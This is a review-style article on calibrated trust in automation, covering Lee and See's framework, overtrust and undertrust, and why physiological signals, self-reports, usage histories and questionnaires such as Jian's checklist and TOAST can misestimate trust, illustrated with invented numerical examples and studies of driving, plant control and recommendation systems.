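# Miscalibrated trust in automation and the limits of single-signal, self-reported and history-based trust measures

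## What trust in automation is, and what it means for it to be calibrated

Trust in automation is a person's attitude toward a machine or program that does part of a task for them, such as an autopilot, a hospital alert system or an AI assistant. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, took up the subject in the 1980s because people often stop watching automation in conditions where it fails, or switch it off where it would have helped. A central aim of the field is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the system performs. Calibrating trust requires assessing both how much a person trusts the system and how much trust the system deserves.

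When a driver on a motorway supervises a car that holds its own lane and speed, trust is the driver's confidence that the car will stay in its lane. Reliance is what the driver does with the system, such as glancing at a phone or keeping both hands on the wheel. The trust the car deserves depends on how well it actually holds the lane on that road and in that weather. These three can differ. In snow, the camera may lose the lane markings while the driver's confidence, built up over dry months, stays the same. A driver who doubts the system may leave it on to attend to a child in the back seat, and a driver who trusts it fully may switch it off because they enjoy driving. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes how too much trust endangers the driver and other road users, while too little leads drivers to keep control when the automation would have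 driven more safely and efficiently.

### Trust as an attitude

Most later work borrows its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The concept applies only when both conditions hold. A driver who knew exactly what the car would do, or who had nothing to lose, would not need to trust it.

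The word "attitude" matters just as much for measurement. Lee and See adopt a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this model trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour that also depends on how busy the person is, how well they understand the situation, and how confident they are in doing the task by hand. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it. Lee and See object to definitions that equate trust with behaviour or intention, because these attribute to trust effects that have other causes.

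The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) note in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* that some philosophers think people merely rely on objects and can trust only what could betray them. The choice of definition can change whether an experiment counts as a success. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 study in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system. The information helped users match their confidence to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, so the intervention worked if trust is an attitude but mostly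 failed if it is an intention.

Lee and See group the information on which people base their trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use fits their intent). Researchers disagree about which kind matters most. Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two experiments with a simulated industrial plant, in which operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) repeated the task with students and found that dependability predicted trust best at every stage, contrary to the original account of how trust develops.

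### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The idea of calibrating trust goes back to Muir. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, identify her 1987 paper on decision aids as the first study explicitly centred on trust in automation. According to Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, she advised designers to make a system's trustworthiness easier to perceive, give users explicit criteria for judging it, help them decide which functions to hand over, and correct whichever parts of their trust were poorly calibrated. On this view, trust should match the system's trustworthiness, so a design that raises trust in a poor system makes matters worse.

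Lee and See plot a person's trust on the vertical axis against the system's capability on the horizontal axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it equals capability. The region above the diagonal is overtrust, and the region below it is what they call distrust and others call undertrust.

Trust can be calibrated on average and still fail to track how a system's capability changes between conditions. Suppose a lane-keeping system handles 98 percent of difficult moments on dry roads and 50 percent in snow, and a driver's trust, put on the same scale, is 76 on dry roads and 72 in snow. If the driver meets the two conditions equally often, average trust and average performance are both 74, so the driver is perfectly calibrated on average. But the driver overtrusts the system by 22 points in snow and undertrusts it by 22 points on dry roads. Lee and See call this poor *resolution*, meaning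 that a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust.

Their remaining property, *specificity*, concerns what the trust applies to. Trust has high functional specificity when it follows the capability of particular functions and modes, as when a driver trusts a car's cruise control but doubts its lane-keeping. It has high temporal specificity when it follows capability from moment to moment, and low temporal specificity when it changes only with long-run changes in capability. Muir and Moray observed limited functional specificity. When operators came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also lost trust in another function of that component, but not in an independent component of the same plant. Extending distrust from one function to the other is sensible if both share a fault and a mistake if they do not. The same operators lost trust at any sign of incompetence,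 even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance.

*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, observes that authors cite the 2004 review mostly for distinguishing calibration, resolution and specificity, although that review also models how context and the user's reasoning shape trust.

Miscalibrated trust can lead to overreliance on automation, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call *misuse*, or to its neglect or underuse, which they call *disuse*. They also describe *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who must work with it. They attribute much disuse to false alarms. If a dangerous condition is rare, even a sensitive alarm will produce mostly false alerts unless its designer accounts for that rarity when setting the threshold.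 Medicine has examples of both misuse and disuse. Wong and colleagues describe clinicians who override medication warnings after too many uninformative ones, and readers of medical images whose work suffers when they rely too heavily on computer-aided detection.

Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and undertrust disuse, but misuse and disuse can also have other causes. The driver with the crying child misuses the system in snow without overtrusting it. An observer who saw only the behaviour would attribute it to overtrust and might prescribe the wrong remedy, such as warning the driver about limits they already know.

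### Two estimates, and what each kind of measure can reach

Nobody can read trust off a person directly. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe it as a latent variable, a quantity that researchers have to infer from something else. They sort the available evidence into three families:

- **Self-report.** People answer a questionnaire, give a rating or describe their trust in their own words. This is the most direct route to an attitude, provided that people can observe their own.
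- **Behaviour.** Researchers record whether people accept the system's advice, hand over the task or check the output. Such records show reliance, from which trust is a further inference.
- **Physiology.** Sensors pick up heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements or brain activity while the person works. These signals arrive continuously and without interrupting the task, but they respond to much besides trust.

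All of these are evidence about how much the person trusts the system, not how much trust it deserves. For example, a user's statement that the car is reliable is evidence about the user. Estimating deserved trust requires examining the system itself, by counting its errors or testing it on the task and in the conditions at hand. Histories need particular care because "track record" can mean either the system's past performance, which is evidence about deserved trust, or the user's past reliance on the system, which is evidence about the user's trust.

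Requiring both estimates rules out a good deal of research. Wischnewski and colleagues searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments on trust calibration and kept 96. To qualify, a study had to assess trust, define or manipulate the system's ability, and compare the two. A study that compared users' trust with and without an explanation did not count unless it also established how good the system was, because a rise in trust is an improvement only if the system merits it.

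Even the studies that qualified compared trust with reliability in ways that answer different questions. Most compared groups and treated trust as calibrated if people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. As Wischnewski and colleagues point out, this shows only that people ranked the systems correctly, and they may still have overtrusted both. Other studies correlated trust with reliability, which comes closer to measuring resolution, though someone whose trust changes too much whenever reliability changes would also score well. A smaller group calculated the ideal amount of reliance and measured departures from it. In one such experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could pass images to an automated aid. From the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, the experimenters could work out that delegating 18 images would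 be too many and 10 too few. This measures how far participants' reliance was from the ideal, but not necessarily their trust, because they might have delegated more images simply to save themselves work.

Complete trust in a system that almost never fails may be nearly right, so very high trust cannot establish overtrust without the second estimate. Beltrão and colleagues showed people short videos about facial recognition or biometric payment. In their guide to interpreting a trust questionnaire, they suggest that the answer "I trust it completely" may indicate overtrust. That answer is a reasonable prompt to look closer, and they insist that context must guide the interpretation.

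A more explicit approach computes both quantities and subtracts. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, a prototype chatbot that monitors trust as people use it, define the trust gap as

estimated trust − estimated deserved trust,

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap above a chosen threshold counts as overtrust, a gap below the negative of that threshold as undertrust, and anything between as calibrated. Ding and colleagues are clear that the program observes neither actual trust nor actual trustworthiness, only approximations to them. The consequence is easy to write down:

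estimated gap = true gap + (error in estimated trust − error in estimated deserved trust).

Suppose a user's trust in a system and the trust it deserves are both 0.8, so the true gap is zero. If a stress signal is misread as doubt, the estimate of the user's trust falls to 0.6, and if a benchmark overstates the system's quality, the estimate of deserved trust rises to 0.9. The computed gap is then 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and a program that acts on it will encourage a well-calibrated user to trust the system more. Errors in the same direction can also cancel, so that the gap looks right by luck. The estimate of deserved trust is no more reliable than the estimate of the user's trust. In the CRiDiT prototype, it draws on a human observer's judgements, which Ding and colleagues note are not measurements of output quality.

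### Complex scenarios and the argument about them

How much such errors matter depends on the setting. Much of the early research, as Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, observe, took place in settings with structured tasks, fairly stable feedback or a single source of information. They contrast these with settings where an AI system's output is probabilistic, time is short, and its advice may conflict with other evidence. A scenario is complex, in the sense that matters for measuring trust, if it has at least one of these features:

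- the system's reliability varies from case to case or over time;
- several tasks or several components compete for the person's attention;
- errors are hard to see when they happen.

Motorway driving in changing weather can meet all of these conditions. Lane-keeping gets worse in snow, the driver also has to watch the mirrors and traffic, and a car drifting slowly toward the edge of its lane looks normal for some seconds. Trust also affects reliance most in these settings. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully and the situation calls for responses that no procedure covers.

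*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), a study of music recommendation, describes self-reports as subjective and disruptive to the user. Kohn and colleagues warn that a rating scale reduces trust to a single value and may miss how it shifts with context and time. Ding and colleagues give heart rate as an example of a poor proxy, because it reflects stress and not necessarily trust. At its strongest, the combined argument against simple trust measures is as follows. In a complex scenario, a single bodily or cognitive signal changes with workload, stress and task difficulty as well as with trust. A self-report captures what a person can and will say about an attitude when asked, which may not be when that attitude matters. An estimate from past behaviour averages over conditions that may no longer hold, so it has the low temporal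 specificity that Lee and See warn of in people. Each estimate can therefore be wrong by enough to matter, and the error cannot be detected from the estimate alone. Collecting more of the same data need not help, because the error is biased in one direction under given conditions and averaging does not remove it.

A few well-documented cases from realistic settings would establish that such estimates can be biased, but not that they always fail. Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust ratings and their use of the automation, and operators who trusted it more monitored it less, which is early evidence against the stronger claim. For someone choosing a measure, it is more useful to know how large the error is, which way it runs, and whether a second source of evidence would reduce it.

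## Theoretical reasons why one signal or a track record can mislead

Some errors in estimating trust follow from arithmetic alone. Indicators of trust also respond to other things, so two quite different levels of trust can produce the same reading, however precise the sensor is.

### One reading, many levels of trust

Consider an invented example. Suppose a person's skin conductance, which rises when they sweat, depends on their trust T and their workload W, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

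skin conductance = 5 − 2T + 3W.

Trust lowers the reading and workload raises it. Because these effects can cancel, a reading of 5.0 fits both a busy operator who trusts the system (T = 0.9, W = 0.6) and an operator with little to do and little trust (T = 0.3, W = 0.2). Any level of trust from 0 to 1 can produce a reading of 5.0 if workload is two thirds as large. Extreme readings narrow the range more. For example, a reading of 7.5 can occur only if trust is 0.25 or less.

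An observer needs to know the workload to solve the equation for trust. If the observer guesses it, the error in the trust estimate is 1.5 times the error in the guess. For example, if the guess is 0.4 and the true workload is 0.6, the trust estimate is 0.3 too low throughout that busy shift, and averaging more readings does not reduce the error.

A second indicator can separate the two operators. Suppose a score based on eye movements equals T − 0.5W, which gives 0.6 for the trusting operator and 0.2 for the doubtful one. This score would mislead on its own because it also depends on workload. It helps here because it combines trust and workload in different proportions from skin conductance. A score equal to T − 1.5W would be zero for both operators and add nothing. With T − 1.4W the scores would be 0.06 and 0.02, too small a difference to detect through ordinary noise. Two indicators can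 separate only two unknowns, so if a warm room also makes operators sweat, the observer needs a third indicator.

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a model of this kind for a simulated reconnaissance task. Participants searched buildings that might hold gunmen, and a robot advised them which armour to wear. Heavy armour made each search slower, but participants who met a gunman while wearing light armour lost 20 seconds. The model has two hidden states, trust and workload, each either low or high, and two indicators: whether the participant took the robot's advice and how long they took to respond. Akash and colleagues assume that trust affects only whether participants take the advice and that workload affects only their response time, so they can fit the two halves of the model separately and need less data.

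There is reason to doubt the assumption that people accept advice because they trust it. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a study of how reliability and task difficulty affect the use of automated aids, people often rely on flawed automation to save mental resources for other tasks. If workload makes people accept more advice, the model will classify some busy participants as trusting.

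The resulting error can be large. *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes many models of this type as using Bayes' rule to revise the probability of each hidden state after each action by the robot or the person. In another invented example, a program starts with a 50 percent probability that a person has high trust. It assumes that people with high trust accept advice 90 percent of the time and people with low trust 60 percent. After five acceptances, it raises the probability of high trust to 88 percent. But if the person is rushed, and rushed people with low trust accept advice 85 percent of the time, the same five acceptances support a probability of only 57 percent.

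### What past use reveals

People choose between using automation and doing the task themselves, which weakens a record of their choices as evidence of trust, even though it looks firmer than a bodily signal. John Lee and Neville Moray proposed in the early 1990s that operators compare their trust in the automation with their self-confidence, meaning their belief that they could do the task without it, and use the automation when their trust is greater.

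Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation that Moray supervised, tested this with a simulated pasteurisation plant whose operators could use three automatic controllers or work by hand. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's general bias for or against automation accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in use. That is a strong result for the theory, but it needed all three ingredients. Gao and Lee later put the idea into an equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, set out:

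preference for automation = trust − self-confidence.

Past use therefore reveals at most the difference between trust and self-confidence. Suppose, with invented values, that a system deserves trust of 0.6. One operator has trust of 0.8 and self-confidence of 0.6, and another has trust of 0.4 and self-confidence of 0.2. The first overtrusts the system and the second undertrusts it, but they use it equally often because the difference is 0.2 for both.

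Self-confidence varies in ways that could produce such cases. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' reliance more in a familiar city, where they were sure of themselves, than in an unfamiliar one. They also describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid, although the aid's performance was based on their own and exactly as good. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real-world automation system, describes some pasteurisation experiments in which participants turned to unreliable automation during faults because they could no longer manage the plant by hand. An observer who saw only the usage log might mistake that for high trust.

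Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues propose a formula that tries to correct for circumstances. It multiplies the share of time a person has the automation on by the automation's failure rate relative to manual control and by the share of lost points that the automation caused. Someone who keeps using a system that is performing badly therefore gets a high trust score. The formula includes how well people perform manually but omits how well they think they perform, which Lee and Moray's account depends on.

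*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) also casts doubt on the rule that people weigh their trust in an aid against their confidence in themselves. In the experiment, 80 students sorted pictured products into intact and faulty ones, first alone and then with an automated aid. Half got an aid that was better than they were at the task, and half got one that was worse. Under the rule, more confident students should have followed the aid less, but Wiczorek and Meyer found no such relation. Earlier trust modestly predicted how far students followed the aid's "pass" signals (r = 0.31), but it did not predict how far they followed its "sort out" signals. Students with the poor aid trusted it less than they trusted themselves, yet they still gave its advice some weight and did worse than they had alone.

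Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate whose opinion should count. The two sets of results may also differ because the tasks did. Lee's operators decided whether to hand over control, whereas the students saw the aid's advice every time and could follow it in part. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* complicates the rule further by mentioning more recent work in which more self-confident people may match their trust to the automation's capabilities better. If the rule fails in some settings, subtracting self-confidence from logged usage will not give a measure of trust there.

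### Turning a history into an estimate

Researchers have used two main kinds of model to describe how trust follows a system's past performance. Lee and Moray's time-series equation predicts a person's trust T on trial t from the trial before:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t).

Here P is the plant's performance, F marks whether a fault occurred, a is random noise, and the remaining symbols are constants. The researchers estimated these constants from trust ratings of 1 to 10 that participants gave after each of 60 trials over three days. Because the equation includes previous trust, trust has inertia. Lee and See explain that a fault has its largest effect immediately and a residual effect that fades exponentially.

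Bayesian models are closer to a tally. Guo and Yang represent trust by a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each success of the automation adds a fixed amount to α, each failure adds a different amount to β, and the predicted trust is α/(α + β). The model incorporates three properties listed in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021): trust at one moment depends on trust just before (continuity), failures count for more than successes (negativity bias), and trust settles down after many interactions (stabilisation). Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that the model predicted people's trust better than Lee and Moray's equation.

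The same arithmetic can estimate deserved trust. In a model by van Maanen and colleagues, a decision aid counts its own and its user's right and wrong answers to determine which of them to rely on. Whether an estimate is wrong depends on whether it is meant to measure the trust people have or the trust the system deserves. If a system gets worse and people are slow to notice, a model that updates slowly predicts their trust correctly, but its estimate is too high as a measure of deserved trust.

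Suppose a program estimates reliability with a running average that gives each new outcome a weight of 0.1 and the old estimate a weight of 0.9. The numbers are invented. The system has been right 95 percent of the time, the estimate stands at 0.95, and then reliability drops to 0.50. After n further cases, the expected estimate is

0.50 + 0.45 × 0.9ⁿ.

After 10 cases the estimate is still 0.66, and it takes 15 cases to fall below 0.60. Throughout that time it is too high, so a person who based their trust on it would overtrust the system. A weight of 0.3 would bring the expected estimate below 0.60 after five cases, but it would also make the estimate unstable. A single chance failure would then cut it from 0.95 to about 0.67 even if the system had not changed.

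A plain tally, which weights every outcome equally, adapts far more slowly. Starting from 95 successes and 5 failures, its expected estimate would take more than 350 cases at the new rate to fall below 0.60. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the automation's ability stays constant, and that each outcome is either good or bad and known immediately after the task. These assumptions tend to fail in complex scenarios.

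Trust is also hard to estimate from a track record because people may not weigh a history evenly. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), 80 people searched a grid alongside software agents that reported 20, 50 or 100 percent of the targets they found. For participants whose agents changed in capability from trial to trial, a model that accounted for the order of events performed better than one that treated each trial separately. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that recent experience may carry extra weight. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary linear models respond in the same way to good and bad performance, so they may not fit people whose trust falls quickly and returns slowly. The paper's model switches between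 equations depending on how well the system is performing.

### Unlike cases and unseen errors

A track record can mislead even if the system never changes. Suppose nine tenths of an AI system's cases are routine and it gets 95 percent of them right, while the remaining tenth are difficult and it gets 50 percent right. These invented figures give an overall accuracy of

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%.

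A user who applies the system's average accuracy of 90.5 percent to every case undertrusts it by 4.5 points on routine cases and overtrusts it by 40.5 points on difficult ones. The average also depends on the mix of cases. If difficult cases rose from 10 to 40 percent of the work, accuracy would fall to 77 percent without any change in the system.

Measures of the user's trust lose information in the same way. In a model by Itoh and Tanaka, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, a person has a separate level of trust for every condition in which the automation might operate, and their single trust rating is the mean of these levels. A user who trusts a system completely in half of all conditions and not at all in the other half would give the same rating as one who trusts it halfway in every condition.

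Many errors never enter the record because nobody notices them, and people notice fewer errors when they check less. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time, again an invented figure, and its user counts every unchecked output as correct. The system appears to be right 95 percent of the time if the user checks a random half of the outputs, and 98 percent if they check a random fifth. The record overstates accuracy even more if the user checks only outputs that look odd and the errors look normal.

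This bias tends to reinforce itself. In the last of Lee's four experiments, operators monitored automation more often if they did not trust it. Lee and See infer that people may check highly trusted automation so rarely that their trust keeps growing despite occasional faults. Distrust can also reinforce itself, because an operator cannot observe an automatic pump controller at work without relying on it. Someone who switches it off after a bad start may never find out that it has improved. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust could lead one operator to engage the automation and another to work by hand, and that their trust would then diverge further. Their usage histories would differ greatly even though they had the same system.

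### What signal fusion can fix

Combining several indicators into one estimate, or signal fusion, is the usual response to the weakness of single ones. How much it helps depends on whether the indicators go wrong together. If two indicators have the same error variance σ², and their errors have a correlation of r, the error variance of their average is

(σ² + σ² + 2rσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + r)/2.

Averaging two indicators halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0). At r = 0.8 it removes only a tenth of the variance, which makes the typical error about 5 percent smaller, and at r = 1 it removes none. If the errors all correlate at 0.8, the variance of the average never falls below 80 percent of the variance for one indicator, no matter how many are added. High correlations are plausible for bodily signals, because the same workload or stress can affect several at once.

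Averaging signals can even make an estimate of trust less accurate. If an observer assumes a workload of 0.4 for both operators in the skin-conductance example, they would estimate trust at 0.6 for each from skin conductance, and at 0.8 and 0.4 from the eye-movement score. The averages are 0.7 and 0.5, which are further from the true values of 0.9 and 0.3 than the eye-movement estimates alone. Solving the two equations for trust and workload together would recover the true values, but that requires knowing how each indicator responds to workload.

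Researchers rarely know such equations in advance, so they train a model on labelled examples. In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp while participants supervised a simulated satellite surveillance system and rated their trust on a slider every 30 seconds. They trained the model on these ratings and then judged it by how closely its output matched them. They also gave all participants the same definition of trust, which should reduce differences in how people interpret the scale.

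A shared definition would not remove a bias that participants have in common. Suppose people report T − 0.2W, where T is their trust and W is their workload, so they understate their trust when they are busy. A model that learned this relation perfectly would also understate trust in busy periods, but it would still get a perfect score because researchers would be testing it against ratings with the same bias. To detect the bias, they would need other evidence, such as behaviour in a task where workload does not affect reliance. Combining several factors into one estimate can also hide why trust changed. Ding and colleagues note that the aggregate estimates in their study show that trust changed but not which factor people were responding to.

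### A simulation in which the worst robot drew the most trust

Computer simulations can explore how trust and deserved trust come apart over longer periods. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams of five people and five robots. In an agent-based simulation, a program follows each individual separately, and here fixed rules raise or lower each simulated person's trust after successes, failures and messages from robots. Each run represented about 33 hours of work, and Kalluri ran every scenario 50 times. Three of the five scenarios show the main pattern, with trust on a scale from 0 to 100:

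| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust | Final trust | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 50.8% |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33.4% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 63.8% |

The scenario with the unreliable robot had the highest trust and the lowest task success. Kalluri concludes that sustained work with unreliable automation can inflate trust, but the high trust may instead reflect the starting values. Kalluri set initial trust at 70 for the team with the unreliable robot and at 20 for the team with the most reliable robot, which represented people with bad earlier experiences. Trust then rose by about 3 points in the first team and 18 in the second. When Kalluri varied reliability and held the other settings fixed, more reliable robots drew more trust (r = 0.59).

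Under the rules of Kalluri's simulation, an initial misjudgement in either direction can survive 33 hours of contrary evidence. If people behave this way, recent performance could be a poor basis for inferring their trust. But the model's fit to human data is mixed. It reproduced four of the eight correlations that Kalluri took from a meta-analysis of human-robot studies. Kalluri also set each failure to count 1.5 times as much as a success, yet total gains in trust exceeded total losses in all five scenarios, even where the robots failed most.

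### When a simple measure is good enough

A single signal is adequate if the other things that affect it stay constant or are measured. In the skin-conductance example, keeping workload within 0.05 of a known value keeps the error in the trust estimate within 0.075. That is often possible in a laboratory but rarely on a motorway. Less control is needed to tell whether one person's trust fell after a particular event, because a before-and-after comparison cancels whatever is constant about that person. However, this works only if the event doesn't change the person's workload, and a system fault usually does.

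Past use is reasonable evidence of trust when self-confidence and workload are steady and switching the automation on or off takes little effort. Asking people how confident they are in doing the task by hand adds little work. Kohn and colleagues recommend considering this rating together with trust ratings because reliance does not always change when trust does.

A system's track record is a good guide to how much trust it deserves if the cases are alike or each kind has its own record. Reliability must also stay stable for longer than the estimate takes to adapt, and someone must check a sample of outputs chosen without regard to whether they look wrong. The sample must include enough difficult cases. At 50 percent accuracy, 100 checked cases give an estimate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If a tenth of the work is difficult, a random sample needs about 1,000 cases to include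 100 difficult ones, so it is more efficient to sample difficult cases deliberately.

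## Questionnaires and people's own accounts compared with what they do

The most common way to find out how much someone trusts a system is to ask them. Kohn and colleagues catalogue 30 measures of trust in automation, 16 of which rely on self-report. Researchers most often write their own questions, usually a single one about how much the person trusts the system, and many never test whether the answers measure trust.

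Some errors in questionnaire answers come from the questions, and better questions can reduce them. Others arise because people do not notice how a system is affecting their decisions, and rewording the questions does little to reduce these errors.

### How the main scales work

The best-known scale is a checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Respondents read 12 statements about a system and rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, that its actions will cause harm, or that the respondent is wary of it. The other seven lean towards trust, including that the system is dependable, that it has integrity, and that the respondent is familiar with it. To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the distrust statements, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12. They can also score trust and distrust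 separately, which makes sense if a person can have both at once. A pilot might consider an autopilot dependable in level flight and still be wary of it on the approach to a runway.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, has nine statements in two groups. One group covers respondents' understanding of what the system should do, how it does it and what its limits are. The other covers performance, with statements that the system behaves consistently and that the respondent feels comfortable relying on its information. Kohn and colleagues classify TOAST as a measure of perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's belief about how much trust the system deserves. That belief usually contributes to trust but differs from it, since someone can accept that flying is safe and still be unable to trust the aircraft they are sitting in.

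Combining the two groups of TOAST statements into one total can also give odd results. A user who knows exactly where a poor system fails should agree strongly that they understand its limits, which raises their total. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this.

Single-item ratings are much quicker. Lee and Moray asked operators of a simulated plant how much they trusted the steam pump's automatic controller. Muir and Moray used a 100-point scale and also asked operators how confident they were in their own rating. Many later researchers dropped the second question, although it helps to interpret the first. A rating of 50 could come from an operator who has watched a system for a week and thinks it mediocre, or from one who doesn't know how good it is.

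### Wording, order and timing

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and how much this distorts a score depends on the wording. Suppose a respondent marks 6 on every line without thinking about the system. On a scale with only positive statements, such as TOAST, their average is 6. On the checklist it is

(7 × 6 + 5 × 2)/12 = 4.3,

which is close to the midpoint of 4. Reversed statements therefore remove most of this bias, though not all of it, because the checklist has more positive statements than negative ones.

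The order of the statements can introduce another bias. The checklist opens with its five distrust statements, and respondents who have just considered whether an ordinary decision aid is deceptive or harmful may then view it more favourably by comparison. Gutzwiller and colleagues reported in 2019 that the checklist is biased towards trust in this way. Shuffling the order for each respondent would spread the effect across all the statements, but it would also make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

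Trust scales also differ in what they measure. The checklist includes a statement about familiarity, so someone who has worked with a bad system for years gets a higher score. The TOAST statement about feeling comfortable relying on the system's information comes close to measuring intention to use it. Other researchers ask only how reliable or accurate the system is and infer trust from the answer, a practice that Kohn and colleagues caution against. Two studies that disagree about whether an explanation raised trust may both be right if their scales measure different things. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) concludes that methods of measuring trust in driving research often lack objectivity, reliability and validity.

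Because a 12-item scale takes a while to fill in, researchers usually hand it out after a block of trials or at the end of the session. By then, respondents have to summarise a period in which their trust may have dropped and recovered. Frequent ratings would show the drop, but they interrupt the task and may prompt people to check a system they would otherwise have left alone. One compromise is to ask participants only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since their last answer. This is quick, but the answers show only relative changes, so researchers need an unbroken series of them to follow a person's trust.

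A trust score for a whole session doesn't show which situations people trust the system in. Walker and colleagues describe a study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. In it, 15 drivers read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their scores on the Jian checklist rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Meanwhile, limitations that the drivers never encountered on the road disappeared from their understanding of the system. The stable scores could therefore include trust in conditions where the manual had warned them that the system might fail. Separate questions about bends, heavy rain and other situations would have been more likely to reveal that trust.

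### How closely ratings follow reliance

If ratings measure trust, they should be related to what people do. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes many behavioural measures as highly correlated with trust. One such measure, from Yu and colleagues, is the reliance rate, the share of all decisions in which the user agreed with the system. In Muir and Moray's study, operators who gave higher ratings used the automation more. The relationship was weaker in Wiczorek and Meyer's study, where students' ratings modestly predicted their response to only one of the aid's two signals.

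Part of the disagreement may be noise. If random error affects both the ratings and the record of reliance, the correlation that researchers observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of reliance record),

where reliability means the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.7 for a single rating and 0.6 for a short record of choices. These are invented values. The observed correlation would be about 0.52, so a modest figure can hide a strong relation.

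Pooling can produce the opposite error. Suppose half the people in an experiment use a good system, rate their trust at around 80 and follow its advice 90 percent of the time. The other half use a poor one, rate their trust at around 40 and follow its advice 50 percent of the time. Trust ratings will correlate strongly with following advice across all participants, even if, among the users of each system, those who gave higher ratings were no more likely to follow its advice. Such ratings would be good enough for comparing two designs but useless for deciding which of ten operators needs a warning.

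Trust ratings are also unlikely to predict reliance when nearly everyone relies on the system. To test whether ratings predict behaviour, researchers need a task in which people sometimes refuse the advice and refusing takes about as much effort as accepting.

### Ratings that changed when the system did not

People's estimates of a system's accuracy can change even when the system does not. Honeycutt and colleagues ran three experiments in which accuracy stayed at 80 percent. In the first, 107 online workers reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which a program had supposedly detected human faces. One group only marked each result as right or wrong, while the other also corrected mistakes by deleting and drawing boxes. Some participants in each group were falsely told that the program would learn from their answers between rounds.

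Participants estimated the program's accuracy after each round, and their estimates fell from the first round to the third. Those who corrected the boxes perceived a greater decline in the program than those who only marked results. Believing that the program was learning made no significant difference.

Honeycutt and colleagues state in their abstract that giving feedback in this task lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. But for the expanded experiment, they report no significant effect of the type of feedback on trust ratings, and the effect on estimated accuracy was at the usual threshold (p = 0.050), which they also count as not significant. Their earlier, smaller version of the experiment had found both effects. They propose that feedback has these effects because people remember errors better after spending time correcting them. This is plausible, but the new results support it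 mainly through participants' impressions of change.

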